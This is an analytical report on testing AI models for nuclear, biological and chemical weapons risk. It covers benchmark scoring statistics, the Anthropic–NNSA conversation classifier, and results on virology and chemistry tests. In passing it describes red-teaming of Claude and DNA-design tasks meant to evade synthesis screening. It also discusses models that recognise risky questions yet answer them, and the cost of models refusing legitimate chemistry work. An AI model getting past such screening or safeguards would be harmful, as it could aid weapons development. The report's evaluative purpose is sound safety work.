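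A test of a model's reliability should avoid overestimating the model, while a test of its danger should avoid underestimating it. Hwang and colleagues, who test reliability, give no credit for a blank answer, as the NRC did with human candidates. OpenAI tests for danger, so it counts refusals as correct. A hypothetical model that gets 35 of 50 questions right, gets 5 wrong and refuses 10 would score 70% under the first rule, failing the operator's exam, and 90% under the second.

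Scores from the two families are hard to compare directly for a similar reason. GPT-4o, the only model with results in both, scored about 54% on OpenAI's general set and 72.5% on NuclearQAv2. OpenAI's questions may well be harder, but about 60% of NuclearQAv2's questions are yes-or-no, so a guess on those is right half the time.

Hwang and colleagues raised an open model's score on the operator's exam by nearly 28 percentage points using public question banks, public handbooks and one workstation. A low score on a nuclear test therefore applies only to the version of an open model that its developer released. Someone else can train the model further, and the material needed to teach it ordinary nuclear engineering is easy to find.

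The other practical difference is whether the questions are public. Acharya and colleagues put NuclearQA online for anyone to download, while OpenAI keeps its questions private. Los Alamos shares the questions from its test on inertial confinement fusion only on reasonable request. This method produces fusion by compressing a small amount of fuel, and it also interests weapons scientists. A large group of the laboratory's scientists supplied questions for the test, which is reported in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026).

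Public tests can still give a rough early warning, because basic nuclear engineering is what Li and colleagues would call a precursor to weapons work. But the leading models can now do most of the exercises in an undergraduate textbook, so useful tests need harder questions. When those questions are about nuclear weapons design, governments classify many of the answers.

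## Nuclear testing that depends on classified information

A developer can ask its model how a nuclear weapon works, but beyond a certain point it cannot grade the answer, because the US government classifies the correct answers and shows them only to people with a security clearance who need them for their work. A company's engineers can count the model's refusals and compare its replies with textbooks and declassified papers. If a reply goes further than those sources, they cannot tell whether it is accurate or made up. Accuracy is what they most need to know, because an accurate design might save an attacker years of work, while following a made-up one might waste months. OpenAI's unclassified question sets stop where the classified information begins.

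Government staff with clearances can write and mark harder questions, but they can't simply send the marks back to the company that developed the model. Suppose an expert reads ten of the model's answers and tells the company that only the seventh is right. The company has the text of that answer, so it now has confirmed weapons information. On a yes-or-no question, a mark of "wrong" reveals just as much. The company therefore can't safely see both its model's answers and the detailed marks. A general verdict is safer to share, but it gives engineers little idea of what to fix.

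### Testing inside a secure system

In April 2024 the NNSA began "red-teaming" Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for nuclear risks. In red-teaming, experts try to make a system fail. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* describes a pilot programme that started with Claude 3 Sonnet, later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to end in February 2025. NNSA staff looked for ways people could misuse the models, for example to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

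Under this arrangement, the model runs inside a secure system, where an expert can ask it a classified question and judge the reply without telling Anthropic anything. Marina Favaro, who led the company's national security policy, told Axios that the government has "unique expertise" for evaluating some of these risks. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, made the same case for her agency. In October 2024 President Biden had also called on the Energy Department, NNSA's parent, to test AI systems in classified settings.

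Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, citing the sensitivity of the work. Outsiders don't know how many questions NNSA asked, how many Claude answered correctly or whether any answer alarmed the experts. Poor answers from Claude would be reassuring if it had never seen the relevant information, but they could also mean that the testers did not try hard enough to draw it out.

Later documents add little about nuclear testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks and about twelve pages on biological ones, according to its contents list. Anthropic concluded there that the model had not crossed "CBRN-4", its next threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but said it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Readers can follow much of the biological evidence for that conclusion,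 but for nuclear weapons they have to trust tests that someone else ran in secret.

### From a list of warning signs to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic then turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as concerning or benign while they are going on.

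NNSA could not reveal classified information and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they checked the labels using artificial prompts. According to its announcement, Anthropic generated hundreds of these from NNSA's example prompts, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier after each round. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

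The design shares a weakness with WMDP, whose writers removed their most sensitive questions before publication. NNSA could list only the warning signs it was able to disclose. If some were too secret, Anthropic's staff could not have built them into the classifier directly, and the artificial prompts may not have tested for them either. NNSA presumably considered this when it chose the indicators, but outsiders cannot judge how much it left out.

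Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The company was already running it on some of Claude's traffic as an experiment.

### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported three results from the artificial prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning ones, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Together these figures reveal the make-up of the test. Write c for the share of prompts that were concerning. Since the only errors were missed concerning prompts, 5.2% of that share must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%:

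0.052 × c = 0.038, so c ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore concerning. A test of about 316 prompts, with about 231 concerning and 85 benign, would fit all the published figures. The classifier would have missed 12 of the concerning prompts.

That mixture is sensible for finding out whether a classifier recognizes dangerous requests, because a test with only three of them would say very little. But it is nothing like real traffic, in which almost everybody is asking about something else. The share of flagged conversations that are really concerning depends heavily on how common such conversations are. If r is that base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate (the share of harmless conversations that the classifier flags), then:

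share of flags that are correct = d × r ÷ [d × r + f × (1 − r)]

Suppose, with invented rates, that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Its detection rate stays at 94.8%. In 10 million conversations, the results would be roughly these:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

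Reviewers would find about 100 harmless conversations for each concerning one among those flagged, even though the classifier would have labelled 99.9% of all conversations correctly. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, so overall accuracy is close to meaningless for rare events.

Anthropic found no false positives, but its test had only about 85 benign prompts. If the true false-positive rate were 3.5%, a test of that size would still produce none about one time in 20, so the result cannot rule out a rate 35 times the 0.1% used in the example. For half of the flags to be correct at this base rate, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000. To establish such a rate with reasonable confidence, Anthropic would need more than 300,000 harmless test conversations with no false positives.

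The estimate is more favourable if false alarms are concentrated in the few conversations that touch on nuclear subjects. Nearly all of them should be, since a classifier for nuclear weapons is unlikely to react to a recipe or a cover letter. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects, 10 million conversations would include 9,900 harmless nuclear ones. Even a false-positive rate of 3.5% among these would produce only about 350 false alarms, or fewer than four for each concerning conversation detected, which human reviewers could manage. Anthropic has not published a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, so it is unclear which calculation is closer to reality.

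### What happened in use

The artificial prompts were too few and too clear-cut to support Anthropic's suggestion, based on the absence of false positives, that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The company describes the prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and says that real traffic was more complex and surprising. When the Middle East and nuclear weapons were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations from people who were only discussing events.

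Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool, hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together. The added context showed that the users were discussing the news. A second stage can greatly reduce the base-rate problem. In the example above, a review that cleared 99% of the harmless flags and none of the concerning ones would leave about 100 harmless conversations and 95 concerning ones. It can't recover concerning conversations that the classifier missed, because it reviews only flagged ones.

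Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged prompts from the company's own red team, whose members were sending deliberately concerning prompts in a routine exercise and did not know the classifier was running. This was a useful unplanned test because the prompts did not come from the set Anthropic had used to adjust the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red team sent, whether the classifier missed any, or whether the team tried to disguise its purpose, as a skilled adversary probably would.

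### Can outsiders check it?

Both partners defend the exercise by saying that each supplies what the other lacks, with the government providing nuclear expertise and the company providing the model and engineers. Anthropic offered the project as a blueprint for other developers and said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool.

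Some nuclear and AI safety specialists distrust the wider trend that includes the partnership. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argue in *Fission for Algorithms*, an AI Now Institute report, that AI companies lack the expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. They also fear that giving companies access to sensitive nuclear data will make proliferation easier, because a model trained on such data can retain it and an attacker may be able to extract it. They mainly criticize the use of language models to prepare licensing documents for nuclear plants, but they extend the argument to weapons work, including OpenAI's partnership with the US national laboratories on nuclear weapons security.

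Anthropic largely shares their premise about expertise. It says that a private company would find it difficult to evaluate these risks alone, and it gave NNSA the final word on which prompts were concerning. The fear about access seems weaker here than in the licensing projects, because NNSA tested the model in a secure environment and handed over indicators at a level it had judged safe to share. Guerra and Khlaaf say that the OpenAI partnership would require giving nuclear secrets to the company, through training or as inputs to the model. That depends on where the model runs. If a laboratory runs its own copy on an isolated network, its staff can enter secrets without OpenAI receiving them.

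The overlap between nuclear power and nuclear weapons, which Guerra and Khlaaf also stress, is a bigger problem for the classifier. Conversations about subjects such as enrichment will be difficult to classify, because an engineering student and someone working on a weapons programme might ask the same question. Tests with clear-cut artificial prompts show least about how well the classifier handles these conversations.

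Outsiders can check very little beyond the arithmetic, because they don't have the prompts or the indicators and can't rerun the classifier. Anthropic does not say whether the published figures come from prompts that it hadn't used to adjust the classifier. If it used the same prompts for both, the detection rate is probably too high, because the company had already corrected the classifier's mistakes on them.

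Secrecy doesn't explain all of these gaps. Anthropic could publish how many conversations the classifier flagged in a month and what share reviewers confirmed as concerning, without revealing any nuclear information or anyone's conversation. NNSA could ask cleared experts who had no part in drawing up the indicators to write new prompts, then release only the detection rate. The public would still have to trust the government about what counts as dangerous, but would no longer have to rely on the classifier's builders to evaluate their own work.

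### The federal order of 2026

A company that depends on one government agency for nuclear testing can lose the tests for reasons unrelated to the tests themselves. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute over a military contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Defense Department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the department insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a "supply chain risk".

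Accounts of the deadline differ. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports that most agencies had to stop at once and that only the Pentagon had six months. According to the Arms Control Association, the whole government had six months. Depending on which account is correct, NNSA had to end any work with Claude immediately or could continue until late August.

In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, Salem (2026) reports that an agency spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology, as the president had directed. The review therefore covered much more than the classifier. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) lists Claude as available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people and designs nuclear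 weapons, and at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

The order did not require Anthropic to switch off the classifier, which runs on the company's own traffic. Losing NNSA's continuing help would be the greater loss. Without it, Anthropic could not get experts with security clearances to examine each new model, and would have to rely on indicators that NNSA compiled from tests of older ones. This problem grows as models improve, because indicators based on what Claude could do in 2024 may miss help that a much stronger model can give.

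On 26 March a federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its lawsuit against the Defense Department. Anthropic argued in the suit that the Pentagon's designation was unprecedented and unlawful. It is unclear how much the injunction protected the work with NNSA. The Energy Department does not seem to have announced the outcome of its review, and neither partner seems to have said publicly whether the testing continues.

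On 1 May, the Defense Department announced AI contracts with seven companies, including Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and Microsoft (SiliconANGLE, *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic*, 2026). These are contracts to supply AI, so they are not evidence that anyone is testing the companies' models for nuclear risks.

On 30 June, NNSA (2026) launched a cloud computing environment for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services, which had helped Anthropic prepare Claude for government use. NNSA presents the environment as a step in modernizing its digital systems. It could also make it easier for cleared staff to test any company's commercial models against classified answers.

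## Biology and chemistry tests, from recall to laboratory troubleshooting

Biologists outside government can write and mark very hard questions about their own laboratory work without a security clearance. Developers have therefore taken testing much further in biology than in nuclear science, and some of their biology tests no longer distinguish well between models. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that, without web access, o1 and o3-mini both scored 86% on WMDP's biology questions and GPT-4.5 scored 85%, although the models differ considerably in size and design. Deep research, which could search the web, scored 90%.

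Scores have hardly moved since. In September 2026 OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions in an experiment with GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported their ordinary accuracy as 84.8%. It did not say how many of the questions were about biology, so the comparison is rough. Still, models had improved greatly in a year and a half, and scores would presumably have risen more if the test could measure that improvement.

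Item response theory, a branch of exam statistics, explains why such a test stops being useful. It estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In one common version, leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

The candidate's ability is θ, the question's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. If P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly, one answer gives information about ability in proportion to a² × P × (1 − P). This is largest when P is 50%. When P is 95%, the same question gives only about a fifth as much information.

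Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND applied this theory to biology tests in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (2026). They found that many tasks are no longer informative, but a group of difficult tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated in that group. The researchers think these difficult tasks are relevant to real-world risks, but the statistics cannot confirm this.

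WMDP's focus on recall is a separate problem. *SciHazard* (2026) presents a rival benchmark, covering 12 disciplines, that is meant to avoid it. Using more obscure facts would make a recall test harder but no more like laboratory work. OpenAI's harder tests are mostly about experiments that have gone wrong.

### The harder tests

The table shows the tests OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5, along with a newer test, TroubleshootingBench. The figures in brackets count refusals as correct answers.

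| Test | Format | Questions | Human baseline | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | Choose one of four answers | 1,520 | Not given | 85% | Not given |
| Virology troubleshooting | Choose one answer (2025); find every true statement (2026) | 350, later 322 | Mean 40%, later 22.1% | 56% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Choose one of four answers | 60 | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | 72% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
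| BioLP-Bench | Short answer | 800 | 38.4% | 29% | Not given |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | 108 | Median 42%, upper baseline 54% | 18% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 156 | 80th percentile 36.4% | Not given | 48.4% (63.5%) |

The virology questions come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. Each describes a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and the model has to work out what is true of it. It may need to identify why a technique failed in that case, which takes more than knowing what the technique is for. On WMDP biology, OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 performed similarly to all its earlier models, but on the virology questions it scored 15 points higher than GPT-4o.

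ProtocolQA tests whether a model can correct a faulty procedure. It began as a multiple-choice test from the research organisation FutureHouse. OpenAI took 108 of the questions and removed the options, so the model has to write the correction itself. It gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. In early 2025, every model scored below the median scientist. The best score was 28%, by deep research.

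ProtocolQA's format does not prevent a model from relying on memory. The test uses commonly published procedures and introduces errors that OpenAI calls "egregious". A model that remembers the original procedure may be able to find the error by comparing the two versions, without understanding why the step matters. It could not do this for a scientist whose procedure is unpublished.

BioLP-Bench also has short-answer questions about faulty procedures. It has many more questions, 800 in total, but they cover only 11 procedures, or more than 70 questions per procedure, so doing well on a few procedures could raise a model's score a lot. OpenAI described ProtocolQA as more diverse and better verified, and included BioLP-Bench only for context. The biology results for GPT-6 Astra do not include BioLP-Bench.

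The tacit-knowledge set, which OpenAI made with Gryphon Scientific, tests knowledge that published procedures leave out. It covers all five stages of creating a biological threat and has two kinds of question. To answer a tacit-knowledge question, a person would have to know people in the field or track down whoever wrote the relevant papers. Only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. OpenAI has never published the set, so models should not have seen it in training.

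GPT-4.5 scored 72% on these supposedly obscure questions and 18% on ProtocolQA, which covers well-known procedures. The format probably explains most of the gap. ProtocolQA gave no answer options, whereas on the other questions a model with a good general grasp of biology can eliminate some wrong options without knowing the right answer. The tests also differ in how obscure the knowledge is, but that seems to have mattered far less for GPT-4.5.

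TroubleshootingBench asks open-ended questions about unpublished material. According to OpenAI, scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to substantially change at least several steps. They then invented three mistakes for each procedure, some of them subtle, and described the failed result. After review by other experts, the test contained 52 procedures and 156 questions, and 12 more scientists took it to provide a baseline. A model cannot solve these questions by remembering a paper, which makes this a better test of practical reasoning than ProtocolQA. It is still a test of reading and writing, because the scientist has already noticed and described the failure, which someone alone in a laboratory would have to do first.

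### What counts as expert performance

OpenAI uses more than one kind of human baseline, and the choice can decide whether a model passes. For the tacit-knowledge set, it combines the most common expert answer to each question into a single set of answers and scores that. This consensus scored 80%, while the expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. The consensus does better because individual experts make different mistakes, and taking the most common answer removes many of them.

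GPT-4.5 was above the second baseline and below the first. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 63.3% is almost equal to the 80th-percentile expert's, but OpenAI compares it with the consensus, although it uses the 80th percentile for most of the other tests. A panel of specialists is an oddly demanding comparison for this purpose, because someone looking for help is unlikely to have even one.

OpenAI has also changed its label for the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA, calling it the consensus score in 2025 and the 80th percentile in 2026. The two scores could be the same in a group of 19 people, but OpenAI doesn't say that they are.

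Experts also specialise, and a virologist who works on influenza may know little about growing poxviruses. SecureBio accounted for this in two sister tests, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts answered questions matched to their own expertise, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), but the median expert still scored below 33% on the first test and below 31% on the second.

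Matching questions to each expert's specialty makes the comparison more favorable to the humans, because the model has to answer every question while each specialist answers only those in their own field. If the model still scores higher, that is fairly strong evidence that its knowledge is broad. However, each expert answers fewer questions, which makes individual scores less reliable, along with any baseline that depends on how individuals rank.

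### The virology scores of late 2026

GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 56% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), eighteen months apart, but the scores aren't comparable because OpenAI changed the scoring. In 2025 the model picked one answer to each question. In 2026 it had to identify every true statement from a list of four to ten, and it received no credit if it missed one or included a false one. Four statements allow 16 possible answers and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely works.

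Humans also did much worse on the stricter version. The average human score was 40% under the old rule, and 36 virology experts averaged 22.1% under the new one. GPT-4.5 scored 1.4 times the human average, and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.5 times. Some of that increase may come from all-or-nothing marking, which can widen the gap between strong and weak candidates.

Models from other companies now score about the same. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. These differences are too small to rank the models, since sampling error alone is about five points either way on a test of this length. Anthropic had also recently updated its testing software, and the older version put Opus 5 ahead, at 59% to 56%. Anthropic considers such deviations unimportant for its assessment of known weapons, which seems right.

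Anthropic calls a virology score notable if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. All three models scored more than 30 percentage points above that threshold, so the threshold can no longer help the company make decisions about new models.

Models that anyone can download are close behind. Reflection AI tested its own open model, Beam, and 12 others on the text-only questions in a revised version of the virology test, called VCT-V2. It also used the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which concerns pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential as weapons, and World-Class Biology, which asks for written answers about research scenarios. SecureBio gave the same three tests to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results:

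| Test | Questions for the open models | Human baseline | Best open model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-V2 | 107 | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 57.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Median below 31% | 61.0% (Beam) | 65.9% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | Mean below 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 61.6% |

The gap between the best open model and GPT-6 Astra is small on the two tests with lists of statements but nearly 14 points on World-Class Biology, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher still, at 67.6%. The comparison is approximate, since different organisations ran the tests and SecureBio left refused questions out of its scores. But the pattern is consistent with the ProtocolQA results. A model can make more kinds of mistakes when it has to write an explanation instead of judging statements, and weaker models make more of these mistakes.

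A test can also stop distinguishing between the best models long before any of them scores 100%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, only one point separated the five best open models. OpenAI says TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation, although GPT-6 Astra's raw score is below 50%. The company is considering retiring both that test and the tacit-knowledge set. As with the nuclear tests, faulty questions may be holding scores down.

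ProtocolQA may therefore remain useful for longer than the newer tests. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled GPT-4.5's score but only matched the median scientist. It scored below the 54% baseline even with refusals counted as correct. This was the only one of OpenAI's four tests for its "High" threshold on which the model fell short. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution.

### From single answers to longer tasks

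A model can answer most questions about a process and still fail to plan it from beginning to end. For example, a model that gets each step of a ten-step plan right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 90% on separate questions about the steps but get the whole plan right only about 35% of the time.

Anthropic developed two long virology tasks with SecureBio and the consultancies Deloitte and Signature Science. In each, the model works as an agent to design the complex process of acquiring a pathogen from start to finish. Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first task and 0.87 on the second. Anthropic concluded from its biology tests as a whole that the model may have crossed the company's threshold for help with known weapons.

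Reflection AI used a narrower task of the same kind from SecureBio, in which an agent designs DNA fragments that could later be joined into a longer sequence. Each model tried each of ten target sequences three times. Eleven of the 13 open models, including Beam, solved all ten at least once. But Beam succeeded on only 82% of its completed attempts, while three other models succeeded on every attempt. Unlike a single run, repeated attempts show whether a user could rely on the model or would have to know which attempts had worked.

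Longer tasks are more realistic but harder to mark. A computer can mark a multiple-choice question with certainty. For the DNA task, a program checks properties such as the length of the fragments and whether they rebuild the target sequence, but nobody makes the DNA. Anthropic plans to drop a related test of whether models can design fragments that avoid the screening used by companies that sell DNA. It increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work biologically. It says the automatic marking may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a functioning virus.

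### Chemistry

Chemistry has had much less attention than biology. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 the WMDP chemistry questions but published no score. All four tests it used to judge GPT-6 Astra against the High threshold are about biology, although the threshold covers both subjects. OpenAI says it uses the biology results as indicators for the whole category because biological threats are potentially more severe.

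A commenter on the forum post *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* points out that a pathogen can multiply as it spreads through a population, while the harm from most chemicals is limited by the amount someone makes and releases. This difference in severity is a good reason to put more effort into biology, but it doesn't make a biology score a good guide to chemistry. Beam was first among Reflection AI's 13 models on the human pathogen questions and tied for third on virology, but it scored 62.4% on WMDP chemistry, near the bottom of a range from 58.6% to 78.2%.

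Reflection AI called Beam's knowledge on the chemistry test "limited". It is limited compared with other models, but Beam scored 19 points above the human expert baseline of 43.3% for WMDP chemistry. That baseline comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), in which every frontier model tested scored significantly above the experts.

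The human score of 43.3% is surprisingly low. On a test with four options per question, someone who knew about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would be expected to score about the same. The questions range from synthesis and purification to procurement and methods of release, and few chemists would know about all of these. A model can outscore such chemists through breadth alone, so the result is weaker evidence of deep knowledge than outscoring specialists on questions from their own fields would be.

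Reflection AI's procedure may also have lowered the scores. It counted as each model's answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as the next piece of text, so the models could not reason or write an answer.

### DualChem

The largest recent effort in chemistry is DualChem, which Scale AI produced under a research agreement with an AI centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. Government specialists helped decide what the test should cover. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 questions in areas including molecular design, synthesis, purification and validation. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them.

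DualChem's questions are deliberately worded so that they don't reveal whether the person asking has a legitimate purpose. This makes the test more realistic than a set of openly malicious requests, which a competent attacker would avoid. Scale AI tested more than 30 models, which averaged about 50%. The best scored about 67%, so the test can still measure differences between models.

Scale AI also gave dual-use chemistry tasks to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry. They scored about 32% on their own and about 48% with a model's help. WMDP scores don't measure how much a model helps people, because a user may fail to get an answer that the model is able to give.

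With help, the graduates did about as well as the average model alone and much worse than the best one. If they used a strong model, they must have lost marks by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. If they used a weaker one, a better model could have helped them more. Sehwag does not say which model they used, how many people took part, or whether those without a model could search the internet. The last omission matters most, because a search engine may have provided some of the same help. The biology trial reported in *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* gave its comparison group internet access, and novices with models still did better.

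The test also checks whether models recognise a risky question and how they respond to it. Models often identified a question as potentially dual-use, but in most of those cases they still gave a substantive answer. Across the models, recognising the risk was only weakly associated with refusing. Scale AI also showed models examples that experts had labelled, then asked them to rate how severe the risk was. Their ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

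Sehwag is only partly right to treat the weak connection between recognition and refusal as a failure, because every DualChem question has a legitimate use by design. A model that refused whenever it detected a possible misuse would be of little help to working chemists and would mostly turn away students and researchers. The poor severity ratings are more worrying, because a model that can't tell a slightly sensitive question from a very dangerous one has no good basis for deciding which to refuse.

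The Shanghai laboratory had found a related problem a year earlier using separate tests for knowledge and refusal. Two open models from Alibaba, Qwen-2.5-7b-instruct and QwQ-32b, refused only 31.1% and 33.7% of the hazardous requests in SOSBench-Chemistry. These low rates are harder to excuse than the answers in DualChem, because *SciHazard* places SOSBench among the tests built from regulated substances or from prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Unlike the Shanghai tests, DualChem measured recognition and refusal on the same questions, so it could show that models answered some questions after recognizing the risk.

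Human experts sometimes disagree about chemistry too. Anthropic asked three chemistry specialists to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped with catastrophic scenarios. Two judged it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

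## How a score is produced and what distorts it

Beam's 62.4% on WMDP chemistry is the share of the 408 questions it answered correctly. For each question, Reflection AI gave the model a short description of the task, the question, four options labelled A to D and the cue "Answer:", with no worked examples. The software took the letter with the highest probability as the model's choice and marked it correct if it matched the answer key.

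A model can't refuse under this protocol, because one letter is always the most likely. Reflection AI acknowledges that this kind of forced choice does not show whether a model would help a user in conversation or could combine its knowledge in a multi-step task.

The score also doesn't reflect how sure the model was. If a model gives A a probability of 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%, and A is correct, it earns the same point as a model that was 99% sure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the probability of the correct letter as the score, which would be 0.4 here. In a true-or-false example, Miller shows that always taking the most likely answer can triple the variance between questions, which makes the average less precise.

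Software has to find the answer in the text a model writes, and small faults can lower the score. Reflection AI's biology prompts showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the sign, and the software treated their clear answers as missing until the team set it to ignore the sign.

Longer answers have to be read to be marked. OpenAI used an earlier model, o1-preview, to mark answers to the long-form biology questions against a rubric, and adjusted both the rubric and the marker after comparing its marks with an expert's. For World-Class Biology, Reflection AI used three open models as markers and took the majority verdict. Versions of all three were also among the 13 models tested, so each marker helped to mark answers from a version of itself. The markers had a reference explanation and a rubric, which should limit any favouritism, but it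 would have been better to use models that weren't being tested.

Even an impartial marker makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. If s is the true share of correct answers, m the share of correct answers that the marker rejects and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then:

recorded score = s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

If a marker rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a true score of 18% becomes 21%, and a true score of 80% becomes 77%. The weaker model's score rises because it gives more wrong answers than right ones, so the marker wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects.

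### Correcting for guessing

With four options instead of two, the expected score of a model that knows a fraction k of the answers becomes k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so:

k = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4.5's score on WMDP biology from 85% to 80%, and Beam's score on the chemistry questions from 62.4% to 50%. The 13 open models that Reflection AI compared ranged from 58.6% to 78.2% in chemistry before the correction and from 45% to 71% after it, so raw scores understate the differences between models.

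The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that could always rule out two of four options and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Its corrected score would imply that it knew a third of the answers, although it was sure of none. OpenAI doesn't give the number of options in its nuclear questions, but the number has little effect on the corrected score. Deep research's 74% on the 87 expert questions becomes 65% with four options and about 68% with five.

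### Sampling error

A different set of equally suitable questions would have produced a somewhat different score. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from an unlimited supply and estimates the uncertainty from the standard error of a proportion, where p is the score and n the number of questions:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

A 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. For deep research on the expert nuclear set, the standard error is √(0.74 × 0.26 ÷ 87), or 4.7 percentage points, so the margin of error is about 9 points.

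| Test and model | Questions | Score | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert nuclear set, deep research | 87 | 74% | 9.2 |
| General nuclear set, deep research | 222 | 77% | 5.5 |
| WMDP chemistry, Beam | 408 | 62.4% | 4.7 |
| WMDP biology, Llama 4 Maverick | 1,273 | 86.4% | 1.8 |

The last margin comes from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, and the others follow from the formula. Halving a margin takes four times as many questions, which is expensive when a specialist has to write each one. The 87 nuclear questions are not a random sample, so the margin is only a rough guide to how a model would score on other questions.

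Chance also affects scores because a model that writes its answers may answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this "prediction noise" and distinguishes it from "data noise", which comes from the chance selection of test questions. OpenAI calculated its confidence intervals for GPT-4.5 by resampling the model's attempts at each question, which captures only prediction noise. With this method, a model that always gave the same answers would get an interval of zero width, even on a ten-question test. OpenAI warned that the method can make intervals too narrow on very small tests.

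Overly narrow confidence intervals seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation software understates standard errors by 40 to 60%. The true margins of error would then be about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

A test with related questions is also less precise than one with the same number of independent questions. TroubleshootingBench has three questions on each of its 52 procedures. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 48.4% was 12 points above the expert baseline. If the 156 results are independent, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the lead is clear. If the model always gets all three questions on a procedure right or all three wrong, the test in effect has only 52 questions and the margin of error is almost 14 points, which is larger than the lead. The true margin of error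 must be between these two figures. Miller found that allowing for such groups of questions tripled the standard error on one popular reading test. The effect could be even larger for BioLP-Bench, which covers only 11 procedures.

### Comparing two models

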